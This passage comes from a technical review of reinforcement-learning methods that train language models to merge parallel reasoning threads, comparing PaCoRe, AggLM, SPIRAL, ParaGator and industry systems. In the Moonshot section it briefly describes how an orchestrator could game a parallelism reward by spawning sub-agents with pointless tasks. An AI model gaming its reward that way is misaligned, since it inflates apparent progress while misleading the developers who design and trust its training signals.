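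PaCoRe applies the recipe on a larger scale. Hu and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter model already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each training prompt contained the concluding passages of 16 to 24 stored threads. Training ran for 700 updates, each using 16 prompts and 64 merged answers per prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the tokens used per problem in brackets.

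| Setting | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one answer | 75.4 (48,000) | 70.6 (34,000) |
| Low: 4 threads, then 1 | 88.1 (243,000) | 75.8 (188,000) |
| Medium: 16 threads, then 1 | 92.9 (869,000) | 76.7 (659,000) |
| High: 32 threads, then 4, then 1 | 94.5 (1,796,000) | 78.2 (1,391,000) |

GPT-5 scored 93.2% on the same HMMT problems with about 16,000 tokens, so the small model needed over a hundred times as many tokens to match it. Most of the improvement comes from the low setting. Going from medium to high doubles the tokens and adds another 1.6 points on HMMT and 1.5 on LiveCodeBench.

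The training also improved results on tasks outside the training data. At the low setting, the share of real software bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified rose from 29.8% to 34.0%. On MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations, the score rose from 33.3% to 48.0% at the high setting.

The first row of the table shows the result of a model answering once, so the gap between it and the other rows includes the benefits of both merging and training. Hu and colleagues separated the two for code and found that the starting model gained very little from reading threads until they trained it to do so.

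### Comparing at equal cost

A trained aggregator should beat a vote that uses the same number of tokens, because otherwise the developer could sample more threads and take a vote instead. Hu and colleagues made this comparison on HMMT 2025, using votes among the starting model's threads.

| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote, 4 threads | 193,000 | 82.3 |
| PaCoRe, low | 243,000 | 88.1 |
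| Vote, 16 threads | 773,000 | 85.9 |
| PaCoRe, medium | 869,000 | 92.9 |
| PaCoRe, high | 1,796,000 | 94.5 |
| Vote, 64 threads | 3,094,000 | 85.1 |
| Vote, 256 threads | 12,376,000 | 84.7 |

Voting levels off at about 85%, so sampling more threads does not raise its score to that of even the low setting. The advantage over voting is smaller on AIME 2025, where a vote among 256 threads scored 90.0%, compared with 89.7% for the low setting and 93.7% for the high setting.

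AggLM saves tokens because its merges are short. Its threads averaged over 10,000 tokens each, and its merges averaged between 3,000 and 3,800. Merging eight threads beat voting among 16 on three of the four competitions, while generating roughly half as many tokens.

Such counts can make the aggregator look more efficient than it is if they include only the tokens a model writes, because the aggregator also has to read the threads. Reading a token usually takes less compute than writing one, however. Venkatraman and colleagues matched the number of model calls instead, which has the same weakness because each of their merge prompts contains four full solutions.

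More threads don't always help. With threads from the 7B model, the 3B Sample Set Aggregator improved from 56.1% with five threads to 59.1% with 15, then fell to 56.8% with 20. Training it on eight threads at a time instead of five didn't fix the drop. Qi and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to keep track of long prompts.

### Threads from other models

If an aggregator worked only with the model whose threads it was trained on, the developer would have to retrain it after every upgrade to that model. The evidence is encouraging, at least in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues trained AggLM only on threads from a 1.7B model, but also tested it on threads from the much stronger Qwen3-8B.

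| Method, with 8 threads from Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single thread | 74.2 | 69.3 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Majority vote | 81.6 | 78.7 | 44.6 | 56.4 |
| Prompted 1.7B aggregator | 79.9 | 76.7 | 48.6 | 57.6 |
| AggLM | 82.4 | 79.7 | 53.0 | 60.7 |

AggLM beats voting by only about a point on the AIME sets, but by 4 and 8 points on the HMMT sets. The model it was trained from solves only 22.8% of HMMT 2025 problems by itself, so AggLM could hardly have reached 60.7% without making good use of the threads.

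Qi and colleagues found similar transfer to larger models of the same family. With threads from a 32B Qwen2.5 model, their 3B aggregator averaged 64.4%, compared with 59.5% for voting. The advantage was smaller with a model from a different family, Meta's Llama 3.1, where the aggregator averaged 42.0%, voting 39.5%, and the 7B scorer 43.4%. Outside mathematics, the gains were small on science and general-knowledge questions and almost absent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, so an aggregator trained on one subject won't necessarily help much in every other.

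### Picking an answer or solving the problem again

When a merged answer is correct, the aggregator may have picked a correct thread, combined useful steps from flawed ones, or ignored the threads and solved the problem itself. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a developer needs other evidence to know what training has taught the aggregator.

The Sample Set Aggregator mostly selects an answer from one of the threads instead of producing a new one. On the Olympiad test set, it was right on 39.8% of questions, and for 34.9% it had copied an answer from a thread. The other 4.9% appeared to be new answers, but Qi and colleagues read such cases by hand and found that in most, the scoring program had failed to extract a correct answer from a thread. The aggregator's written reasoning also shrank rapidly during training, often to just the placeholder text from its instructions.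 A version trained to answer without reasoning did only slightly worse.

AggLM reasons at more length. In one published example, its threads give the answers 15, 28 and 508, and it returns 510, which is correct. Zhao and colleagues present this as synthesis, but it could also be a fresh solution, because in the final write-up AggLM works out the corners of a triangle and then its area from the beginning.

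Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, added the missing control by having a model answer each question twice, first after reading four threads and then without seeing any. Both runs used the same settings and length limit. The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which Venkatraman and colleagues also used, but it was not trained to merge answers. The test used 60 problems from AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, grouped by how many of the four threads were right.

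| Correct threads among the four | Merged answer (%) | Fresh attempt (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

The top row, where every thread was wrong, is the most important. The merged answer was still right 15.5% of the time, but the model did much better when it never saw the threads, so the 15.5% does not show synthesis. Of its wrong merged answers, 85% on AIME and 89% on HMMT repeated a wrong answer from one of the threads. Giving the model solutions to unrelated problems also lowered its accuracy, so a long, distracting prompt may be part of the cause. The model also wrote less when it had threads to read, about 1,700 tokens compared with 8,300 for a fresh attempt.

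In the middle row, merging does far better than voting. It also beats a fresh attempt by a large margin, but that difference is not statistically significant. The difference between merging and voting in the bottom row is also inconclusive. A real system can't determine which row applies, so it can't choose the best method each time. The threads in this experiment also stopped at their first answer, which removed any later corrections.

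Farmanfarmaian did not test trained aggregators, but Zhao and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of the same comparison. When they gave AggLM weak threads, written with thinking mode turned off, it scored 30.0% on AIME 2024. The model AggLM started from scores 50.9% on that competition when it works alone with thinking mode on. AggLM also scored lower on the other three competitions, by 5 to 16 points. A fresh attempt uses about three times as many tokens as a merge, but training does not seem to stop weak threads from limiting an aggregator's accuracy.

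Running the same control at each stage of training would show whether PaCoRe's growing success on all-wrong sets of threads is "genuine synthesis", as Hu and colleagues interpret it. Some evidence supports them. On code, the starting model almost never referred to the threads in its reasoning and tended to start from scratch. It referred to them much more often as training progressed, so it did at least learn to consult them.

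Combining information from different threads is also possible in principle. In a toy task where the answer was the sum of two numbers, each supplied by a different wrong thread, Farmanfarmaian's untrained model succeeded 76.7% of the time with the threads and never without them. It is unknown how often anything similar happens on real problems.

### The threads get no feedback

However well it merges, an aggregator depends on what the threads contain. On HMMT 2025, AggLM is already within about 12 points of pass@8.

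The results from Qi and colleagues suggest that improving the threads raises the average score more than enlarging the aggregator does. Going from a 0.5B to a 3B aggregator raised the average by 1.4 points. Keeping the 3B aggregator and taking the threads from a 32B model instead of a 7B one raised it by 8.3 points.

Threads can also become more useful without becoming more accurate. Aggarwal and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random each token choice is, from 0.6 to 1.0. Single-thread accuracy stayed at about 66%, but pass@k rose from 81.0% to 81.7% and accuracy after merging rose from 74.1% to 75.2%. These gains are small, but a reward based only on each thread's own correctness would not reflect them.

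Training only the aggregator can't encourage such threads. If the same model writes and merges the threads, this training may make its threads worse. Aggarwal and colleagues found that training a shared model only on merging stored threads improved its merged answers but made its first attempts worse.

The recipe also doesn't make the thread model more likely to write another thread like the first one in the primes example, which had a complete list but the wrong sum. To do that, the thread model has to be trained on the reward for the merged answer, as it is in SPIRAL.

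## Training the threads on the success of the merged answer

Hamid and colleagues derive SPIRAL's update, which carries the final reward back through the aggregator to the threads, from the full objective.

### One reward, two updates

Suppose that one set of weights, $\theta$, both writes the threads and merges them, as in SPIRAL's experiments. The probability of drawing particular threads and then a particular merged answer is a product:

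$$P_\theta = \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_*\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

The average reward is the sum of $P_\theta \cdot r$ over everything the system could write. The checker's verdict $r$ doesn't depend on the weights, so training can raise the average only by making successful outcomes more probable. The identity $\nabla P = P\,\nabla\log P$ gives the direction of that change. Because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, the gradient splits into two terms:

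$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[f\cdot(g_1+\dots+g_n)\big]}_{\text{updates the threads}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r\cdot g_*\big]}_{\text{updates the aggregator}}$$

Here $J$ is the average reward. The vector $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of thread $i$, the direction to change the weights to make that thread more likely, and $g_*$ is the corresponding gradient for the merged answer. The set score, $f$, is the average reward for the answers the aggregator produces from those $n$ threads.

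The second term is ordinary reinforcement learning with the threads in the prompt. Aggregator-only training uses only this term, because the threads come from frozen weights. Joint training adds the first term, which gives every thread in a set the same score, regardless of that thread's own answer. If the threads and the aggregator have separate weights, the first term updates the thread model and the second updates the aggregator.

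Hamid and colleagues call the first term set reinforcement learning. The training method comes from *Poly-EPO* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning only when the set's score can't be split into separate scores for its members. The success of a merge usually can't be split this way, because a thread's usefulness can depend on which other threads it is merged with.

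### How a wrong thread earns credit

Four new threads try the same primes question. Thread A lists all eight primes but adds them up to 67. Thread B leaves out 19 and correctly adds the other seven to get 58. Threads C and D give wrong numbers with no working. All four fail the check, so the model learns nothing from them if each thread is rewarded for its own answer.

Suppose the aggregator reads two threads at a time and is bad at both listing primes and adding long sums. When it reads A and B, it finds that B's list is missing 19, adds 19 to 58 and returns 77. It fails with every other pair.

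There are six possible pairs and one succeeds, so the average set score, which serves as the baseline, is 1/6. The pair {A, B} has an advantage of 1 − 1/6 = +5/6, and each of the other five has −1/6. A thread's credit is the average advantage of the pairs that contain it:

| Thread | Advantages of its three pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| A | +5/6, −1/6, −1/6 | +1/6 |
| B | +5/6, −1/6, −1/6 | +1/6 |
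| C | −1/6, −1/6, −1/6 | −1/6 |
| D | −1/6, −1/6, −1/6 | −1/6 |

The update makes threads like A and B more likely and threads like C and D less likely, although all four answers are wrong.

The overlap between pairs also limits the credit a thread gets for being paired with a stronger one. If A alone were enough for the aggregator to succeed, the three pairs containing A would succeed and the baseline would be 1/2. A would then receive +1/2. B would be in one successful pair and two failed ones, so it would receive −1/6.

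A more obvious way to measure a thread's contribution is to remove it and see whether the merge still works. *Poly-EPO* rules out such "leave-one-out" estimates because they break the shared credit. With the pair {A, B}, for example, removing either thread turns success into failure, so each would appear to deserve all the credit. Hamid and colleagues note that leave-one-out estimates do suit voting and pass@k, where the final answer comes from an identifiable thread.

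Testing every set would take too much compute, so SPIRAL draws eight threads per problem, which form 70 possible sets of four, and tests only four of those sets. A thread appears in two of them on average, and about 6% of threads appear in none and get no update. The credit from a single draw is therefore rough. Hamid and colleagues prove that this credit is right on average, up to a constant factor, as long as training samples at least two sets and treats different orderings of the same threads as different sets. Their code ignores the ordering, so the proof applies exactly to the code only if order doesn't affect the merge.

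The aggregator runs four times on each set, and the share of correct merged answers is the set's score. To update the aggregator, SPIRAL compares each merged answer only with the others from the same set, so the aggregator isn't rewarded for having received good threads. If three of the four answers are correct, those three get +1/4 and the wrong one gets −3/4.

### SPIRAL compared with ordinary training

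Hamid and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems, one with SPIRAL and the other with GRPO, which rewards each answer for its own correctness.

Both copies could write up to 98,304 tokens per problem during training. SPIRAL had 8 threads and 16 merged answers of up to 4,096 tokens each, and GRPO had 12 answers of up to 8,192. Their compute was only roughly equal, because this limit doesn't include the compute used to read four threads before each merge.

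| Way of answering after training | SPIRAL compared with GRPO |
|---|---|
| One chain | About equal |
| Majority vote | About equal |
| At least one of *k* threads right (pass@k) | Up to 11 times as efficient |
| Recursive merging, 8 threads read 4 at a time | Up to 13.5% higher |

The efficiency figure presumably means GRPO needs up to 11 times as many threads to solve the same share of problems. The 13.5% comes from the body of the paper, but the abstract gives 15%.

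SPIRAL can have equal accuracy on single chains but higher pass@k if its successes are spread over more problems. A model that always solves the same half of a test and a model that solves every problem half the time both score 50% with one thread. With two threads, the first still solves 50% and the second solves 75%. Voting doesn't benefit in the same way, because it needs the right answer to be the most common one.

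The recursive merging result is harder to interpret because it compares a model trained to merge with one that wasn't, and training the aggregator alone already produces large gains over an untrained aggregator. To show that rewarding the threads adds anything, the researchers would need a third copy of the model trained with only the second gradient term, but they compared SPIRAL only with GRPO and the starting model.

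The pass@k result is also inconclusive, although it involves no merging. GRPO can narrow a model's range of solutions. Training only the aggregator doesn't directly narrow the threads' range, so it might also preserve high pass@k. Another useful comparison would be a model whose threads and merging are trained on separate rewards.

Even with joint training, designers still decide much of how the system works. *Hermes* (2026) observes that SPIRAL, PaCoRe and similar methods generally teach a model to carry out a strategy fixed in the surrounding code. SPIRAL, for example, always trains on sets of four threads. Hamid and colleagues describe a version that would train on sets of different sizes, but say it would take a lot of compute.

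### ParaGator's separate rewards

The third part of Aggarwal and colleagues' paper presents ParaGator, the method that rewards threads for pass@k and merged answers for their own correctness.

For a group of $N$ threads of which $w$ are wrong, the threads' advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = 1-\mu, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = 1-\mu-\frac{\binom{w-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N-1}{k-1}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average pass@k reward over all possible sets of $k$ threads. The fraction is the chance that, for a wrong thread, the other $k-1$ threads in its set are all wrong too.

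If two of eight threads are right and $k$ is 4, 55 of the 70 possible sets contain a right thread, so $\mu$ is 0.79. Each right thread gets an advantage of about +0.21 and each wrong one about −0.07. Ordinary training, without the division by the standard deviation, would give +0.75 and −0.25. If five of the eight threads are right, every set of four contains at least one of them, so all the advantages are zero. Ordinary training would continue to reinforce the five right threads, but the pass@k reward no longer pushes the model towards the solution it already produces most often.

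This formula is equivalent to averaging over sets, as SPIRAL does, but it scores each set differently. SPIRAL scores a set highly if the aggregator can get the right answer from it, while ParaGator gives a set a score of 1 if it contains a correct thread, whether or not the aggregator uses that thread. ParaGator is therefore co-training with separate rewards.

Separate rewards give no credit to threads that are wrong but useful. In the primes example, every pair would score 0, so the model would learn nothing from A and B. If only one thread were right, it would also earn full credit even if the aggregator always rejected it. ByteDance's system has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues chose not to pass later rewards back to earlier turns because doing so makes training more sensitive to its settings.

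On the other hand, separate rewards require less merging during training. The checker can score the threads directly, while SPIRAL uses two-thirds of its token budget for merged answers, which both score the threads and train the aggregator. Separate rewards for the threads also don't depend on the aggregator, so a poor aggregator can't distort them early in training.

How much the separation loses depends on what the aggregator can do. If it can only pass on right answers already in the threads, raising pass@k is a good way to help it. Aggarwal and colleagues support this view with an experiment on two 4-billion-parameter models, in which accuracy never exceeded the pass@4 of the original threads over repeated rounds of merging.

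They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no previous post-training, on 10,000 mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

| What the training rewarded | First threads (%) | After one merge (%) | After three merges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained model) | 15.5 | 14.3 | 11.5 |
| Threads for own correctness | 24.9 | 26.5 | 28.1 |
| Merging of stored threads | 19.7 | 25.5 | 31.5 |
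| Merging, and threads for own correctness | 24.9 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Merging, and threads for pass@k (ParaGator) | 26.2 | 30.3 | 34.0 |

The last two rows differ only in the threads' reward, and the gap between them after three merges is 6.5 points. ParaGator's threads were also more likely to include a right answer, with an average pass@4 of 37.2% compared with 33.2%. (The paper prints 33.2% as ParaGator's average, but its four benchmark scores average 37.2%.)

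Training on merging alone produced the largest improvement from the first threads to the final answer, nearly 12 points. The resulting model's first threads were better than the untrained model's but much worse than those from methods that rewarded threads directly. Its final score of 31.5% was higher than its first threads' pass@4 of 27.4%, so a trained model's final score can exceed its pass@4. Repeated merging may have drawn on more than four threads, or the aggregator may have solved some problems from scratch.

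Aggarwal and colleagues also list a method that trains only the merging but uses newly written threads instead of stored ones. They report no benchmark scores for it, so it is unclear how much of ParaGator's advantage over the third row comes from rewarding the threads and how much from using newly written ones.

The choice of reward mattered less for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. After further training on 30,000 mathematics and science questions, ParaGator's merged answers scored 61.4% on competition mathematics, compared with 58.9% for the version that rewarded threads for their own correctness. Most of that difference came from AIME, where a 7-point lead amounts to about two of the 30 problems. On scientific reasoning, ParaGator scored slightly lower than that version, 58.1% compared with 58.7%. A version with threads trained in the ordinary way, without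 training in merging, scored 58.8% on the mathematics and 57.1% on the science.

### Why threads become alike

ParaGator's pass@k reward is meant to counter a side effect of ordinary training, which rewards each thread for its own correctness and so can lead every thread to use the same method. Suppose that, for some type of problem, one method works 60% of the time and another works 50% of the time, independently of the first, and the model can't tell in advance which will work. Under ordinary training, the best policy is always to use the first method. But if repeated attempts with that method fail on the same problems, two threads using it still solve only 60% of them, whereas one thread with each method would solve 80%.

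Guo and colleagues describe the problem in terms of information. They add up what each thread reveals about the answer beyond what the earlier threads have already revealed:

$$I(\mathcal{P};Y\mid Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(P_i;Y\mid P_{1:i-1},Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $Y$ the correct answer and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of threads $P_1,\dots,P_N$. If the threads are near-copies, the later terms approach zero, which the paper calls "mutual information saturation".

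The formula is best read as an illustration of the problem. The paper also treats $Y$ as completely determined by $Q$, which makes every term zero. The account makes sense only if $Y$ stands for whatever is still uncertain to someone who doesn't yet know the answer.

Their main experimental evidence is also weaker than it first appears. On HMMT 2025, pass@k kept rising after majority voting had levelled off. But voting levels off even when threads are varied, because it settles on the model's most common answer, and the rise in pass@k shows that later threads were still finding new right answers. The experiment also tested only one model and did not compare results before and after reinforcement learning.

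### Writing outlines before the threads

Guo and colleagues' remedy is outline-guided path exploration (OPE). The model first writes four outlines one after another, so each can differ from the earlier ones. Four threads then follow one outline each, without access to the other threads.

Training began with Qwen3-8B-Base, which first learned the format from 5,400 worked examples from another model. It then alternated between two kinds of reinforcement learning, with two rounds of each. In one, the reward for a set of outlines was the average accuracy of 16 threads that followed them. In the other, each thread was rewarded for its own correctness. Neither reward depends on a merged answer. The outline reward also doesn't directly favour variety, since four copies of the safest outline could get the highest average, so any variety has to come from the format and the initial examples.

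The comparison model learned from the same number of examples and then went through ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. The results are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, using four threads.

| Method | Ordinary threads (%) | Threads with outlines (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single thread | 35.5 | 38.5 |
| Majority vote | 36.6 | 40.5 |
| At least one of 4 right | 47.2 | 50.6 |
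| Summary by Qwen3-8B | 48.8 | 50.8 |

Outlines improved every average, but most of the gain seems to come from better individual threads. Single-thread accuracy rose by 2.9 points and pass@4 by 3.4, so the gap between them hardly changed. Across 256 threads per problem, the number of distinct answers rose from 23.5 to 27.6, which is some direct evidence of greater variety. The comparison holds training steps equal, but not compute, and scoring the outlines requires many extra threads.

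The summary results deserve particular caution because the summariser may have solved some problems itself. Before reinforcement learning, ordinary threads contained a right answer on 42.3% of questions, yet the summariser scored 48.1%, so it must have produced some right answers that none of the threads contained. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised single-thread accuracy by 5.2 points but the summary score by only 0.7. Guo and colleagues attribute the small gain in the summary score to redundant threads, but the summariser may also have already been able to solve many of the problems that the improved threads now got right.

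### Parallel branches that repeat each other

Rewarding the merged answer doesn't guarantee varied attempts either. *Parallel-R1* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. In this method from Tencent, the model opens a parallel block within a single response, writes two or more branches, summarises them and continues. These branches aren't threads in the sense used here, because they all start from the same partial solution. But the reward for the final answer applies to the whole response, so it trains the branches and the summary together.

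In the version that hides branches from one another, the model used parallel blocks in 13.6% of its answers when trained on accuracy alone. It used them in 63.0% when a fifth of the training steps added a bonus for correct answers that contained a block. Average accuracy barely changed, at 47.1% without the bonus and 46.8% with it. The blocks moved later in the response as training continued, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as the model shifting from exploring possible solutions to checking an answer it has already found.

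In *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) reproduced Parallel-R1 and examined 1,156 parallel blocks, each with two branches. GPT-5-mini compared the methods, structure and style of the two branches in each block, and gave 61.8% of the pairs a similarity score of at least 0.9.

In one published example, a model had to find how many complex numbers satisfy $z^5=\bar z$. The answer is 7, but the model made an algebra mistake before opening the block, and both branches inherited it and reached 8. Independent threads would have started before the mistake, so they could have avoided it.

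Qian and colleagues attribute the similarity between branches to the reward. All the branches come from the same weights, so rewarding the final answer pushes each of them towards the approach that succeeds most reliably. But they give no count from before training, so their count can't show that training made the branches more alike. Some similarity is also to be expected if the model uses late blocks to check an answer.

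The argument about the reward matters for SPIRAL, which also rewards only the final answer. It is convincing when one approach nearly always works, because several copies of it earn the full reward. It fails for threads A and B, because the aggregator needs both. A reward for the merged answer therefore favours variety only when variety improves that answer. Qian and colleagues say their analysis doesn't show that collapse is inevitable. In SPIRAL's training, the randomness of the threads' token choices fell less readily than under GRPO, which suggests that rewarding the merged answer can preserve more variety than rewarding each answer separately.

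Their remedy adds a small reward when two branches begin with different tokens. It applies in only two of every ten training steps, so that the model doesn't put variety ahead of correctness. The average over seven measures on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 51.3%. Nearly half of that increase comes from one measure, pass@16 on AIME 2024, which rose from 37.1% to 43.3%, though another table in the paper lists 40.2% instead of 43.3%.

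The branches shared far fewer words after this training, and GPT-5-mini rated their methods as more varied. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a different first word doesn't guarantee a different method. Rewarding differences across whole branches worked less well, lowering the average to 47.8%.

With 256 complete responses per problem on AIME 2025, the remedy produced at least one correct response on 57.0% of problems, compared with 50.9% for Parallel-R1 and 56.0% for ordinary GRPO without parallel blocks. So at that scale, the remedy mostly recovered coverage that Parallel-R1 had lost.

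## What joint training costs and how much it gains

SPIRAL and ParaGator report results for models with 4 billion parameters. A developer with a strong model and a working heavy mode has more to lose from a new training scheme. The most useful evidence for such a developer comes from Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance, who trained a 36-billion-parameter model for competitive programming and compared two ways of preparing it for parallel reasoning.

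### ByteDance's programming system

The system runs up to 16 threads. In each thread, the model writes a program and then checks it eight times, judging it right or wrong each time. If all eight verdicts are "right", the thread stops. Otherwise, the model reads the reasoning behind one randomly chosen "wrong" verdict and writes a repaired program. A thread can go through 16 rounds, so one problem can produce up to 256 candidate programs. The system returns the program with the most "right" verdicts. It breaks ties in favour of earlier rounds, because a repair based on a mistaken verdict can break a correct program.

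The test set was AetherCode, which has 456 problems from contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test. All figures are approximate.

| Setting | Tokens per problem | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no checking | 60,000 | 34 |
| One thread, up to 16 rounds | 500,000 | 55 |
| 16 threads, up to 16 rounds each | 7,600,000 | 61 |

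GPT-5 at high effort solved about 46%. Most of the gain comes from checking and repairing within one thread, and the last 6 points take 15 times as many tokens. The full system only matches the underlying model's pass@16, so a perfect selector could get the same score from 16 unchecked programs, which would take about a million tokens.

These results are for the version that Zhang and colleagues call end-to-end. They compared it with a version trained in separate stages, first on judging programs and then on writing them. That training had no stage for repairs, and the judging stage ended before the model learned to write the programs it would later judge. The end-to-end version is trained on the whole sequence of writing programs, judging them and using the verdicts to repair them.

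With a single program per problem, the separate version led 38% to 34%. The end-to-end version caught up at around 2 million tokens per problem and led 61% to 60% at the largest setting.

Neither version is an example of joint training, because each turn earns only its own reward. The paper writes the alternative, which passes later rewards back to earlier turns, as

$$R_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k$$

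where $r_k$ is the reward for turn *k*, $T$ is the last turn, and $\gamma$ determines how much of the later rewards reaches turn *t*. Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero. The threads also never meet during training, since each practice run is a single thread and the system compares threads only at test time.

Both versions therefore use co-training with separate rewards, and the aggregator combines a trained verifier with a fixed rule. The comparison measures the benefit of training each step in its proper context, but it can't measure what a shared reward would add.

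### A gain of one point

A one-point lead on 456 problems is a difference of about five problems. At this level of accuracy, the choice of problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 2.3 points. Both versions were tested on the same problems, which cancels some of that variation, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one version is better.

Zhang and colleagues also used an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) for the separately trained version, rather than the best one available, because the final checkpoint wrote over 100,000 tokens per program and was too slow to run through many rounds. That is a fair practical reason, but the comparison doesn't show how well separate training could have done with enough time.

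For a product, the 4-point loss on single programs may matter more than the 1-point gain. A company that serves the same weights in its ordinary and heavy modes would give ordinary users worse programs. Even heavy-mode users would benefit only above about 2 million tokens per problem. SPIRAL's single chains were about as accurate as GRPO's, so it did not have this drawback.

Joint training can also go wrong in more ways. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of turning rewards into advantages. One compares every turn with the average reward of the whole batch. Suppose a batch has equal numbers of verdicts and programs, and 85% of the verdicts and 35% of the programs are right, so the average reward is 0.6. Before scaling, every correct turn gets an advantage of +0.4 and every wrong turn gets −0.6. The average advantage is then +0.25 for verdicts and −0.25 for programs, because judging programs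 is easier than writing them. In theory these offsets cancel over many samples, but they make each update noisier.

The other method compares each turn only with turns at the same position in the sequence, so it never compares a program with a verdict. It reached 61%, compared with about 51% for the first method. The 10-point gap overstates the difference, because limited compute kept the researchers from testing the weaker model with more than 8 threads and 8 rounds. Even at similar token counts, though, the weaker model was well behind.

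Training the model to judge programs before training it to write them was simpler than end-to-end training and had a clearer benefit. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the model's single-program accuracy rose from about 33% to 38% for a similar number of tokens, even though the two tasks shared no reward.

The verifier could also be better. In a test of an early checkpoint with eight threads and no repairs, the system solved about 43% of problems when it chose a program using one verdict on each, and 48% when it used eight. Pass@8 was 54%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the verifier's ability is the main limit, and suggest training it longer and on more varied examples. A developer could do both without joint training.

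### The cost of one training problem

SPIRAL uses 8 threads and 16 merged answers per problem, so we can directly estimate what joint training adds. Training only the aggregator could reuse 8 stored threads instead of generating new ones.

| Tokens written per visit to a problem, at most | Aggregator-only training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Threads | 0 | 32,768 |
| Merged answers | 65,536 | 65,536 |
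| Total | 65,536 | 98,304 |

The stored threads must be generated once, so the first pass through the problems takes the same number of tokens with or without joint training. SPIRAL goes through its problems twice, so joint training generates 20% more tokens. With many passes, the difference approaches 50%.

The difference grows as threads get longer relative to merges. If a thread has $T$ tokens and a merged answer has $A$, joint training at these settings generates $1 + T/(2A)$ times as many tokens per visit as aggregator-only training. AggLM's threads were about three times as long as its merges, which would make the ratio 2.5. Aggregator-only training can also use fewer merges, because eight merged answers from a single set of threads are enough for an update. Joint training needs several sets because it compares them to assign credit to each thread.

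Joint training involves reading tokens as well as writing them. Each merge in SPIRAL may have to read 16,384 tokens of threads. ByteDance's longest training runs reached 100,000 tokens per response, and four whole threads of that length would make a prompt of 400,000 tokens. Passing on only the concluding parts, as PaCoRe does, would shorten the prompt, but a single right-or-wrong result would still have to guide the update of every token in each long thread. Merging also can't begin until the threads are finished, so every training step has to wait for both the threads and the merge, while training on stored threads would only have to wait for the merge.

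SPIRAL limited each response to 4,096 tokens, but Hamid and colleagues still had to control length to keep training within their compute budget. They gave no positive credit to responses that ran past a target length, even successful ones. They also updated only a small add-on to the model's weights (a method called LoRA), so their experiment gives little evidence about the stability of full training at a larger scale.

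For a large company, though, the token count alone probably wouldn't decide whether to use joint training. If each of SPIRAL's 24 responses had 60,000 tokens, the length of one ByteDance program, one training problem would take 1.44 million tokens. A single pass over 10,000 problems, roughly the number in ByteDance's training set, would take 14.4 billion. ByteDance's full system would write that many tokens answering about 1,900 questions. This estimate leaves out the reading, the weight updates and any failed runs. Still, if joint training let a busy product use half as many threads, the tokens saved could soon exceed the extra tokens used in training. No published experiment shows such a saving for a strong model.

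### Moonshot's frozen sub-agents

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, decided against training all the agents in its Agent Swarm together. In this system, which it introduced with *Kimi K2.5*, reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator, the model that assigns subtasks and assembles the reports. The sub-agents run on fixed earlier checkpoints, and training treats their reports as outside information, like search results, rather than as decisions to reward.

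The company's reasons were that it was unclear which agents deserved credit for a result and that training was unstable. Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the orchestrator to a football coach whose team "falls into chaos" if all the players change tactics at once.

Training the orchestrator alone still needed extra incentives. The reward has three parts:

$$r=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

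The first part of the reward encourages the orchestrator to create sub-agents, because it can otherwise end up doing all the work alone. The orchestrator could earn this part by creating many sub-agents with pointless tasks, so the second part rewards finished subtasks. The last part measures the quality of the final result. Moonshot lowers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the weights on the first two parts, to zero during training, so that only the quality of the result is rewarded.

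Moonshot also limits "critical steps" instead of total steps. In each stage, it counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the sub-agent that takes the most steps. If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents then take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31. Splitting the 30-step job evenly between two sub-agents would lower the count to 16, but splitting the shorter jobs would not reduce it.

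On searches that cover many sources, the swarm scored 79.0% on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and it was up to 4.5 times as fast. Moonshot reports no results for a swarm with trained sub-agents, so the effect of freezing them is unknown.

When asked to find the top creators in 100 YouTube categories, Agent Swarm assigns each category to a different sub-agent, so it has no competing answers to merge. It can also collect several opinions on one question and reconcile them. Still, the lack of competing answers in tasks like the YouTube search weakens Moonshot's decision as an argument against joint training in a heavy mode.

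Credit is easier to assign in a heavy mode because the threads are interchangeable attempts at the same question. SPIRAL can put a thread into several sets and measure which sets succeed. Threads that each report on a different YouTube category aren't interchangeable.

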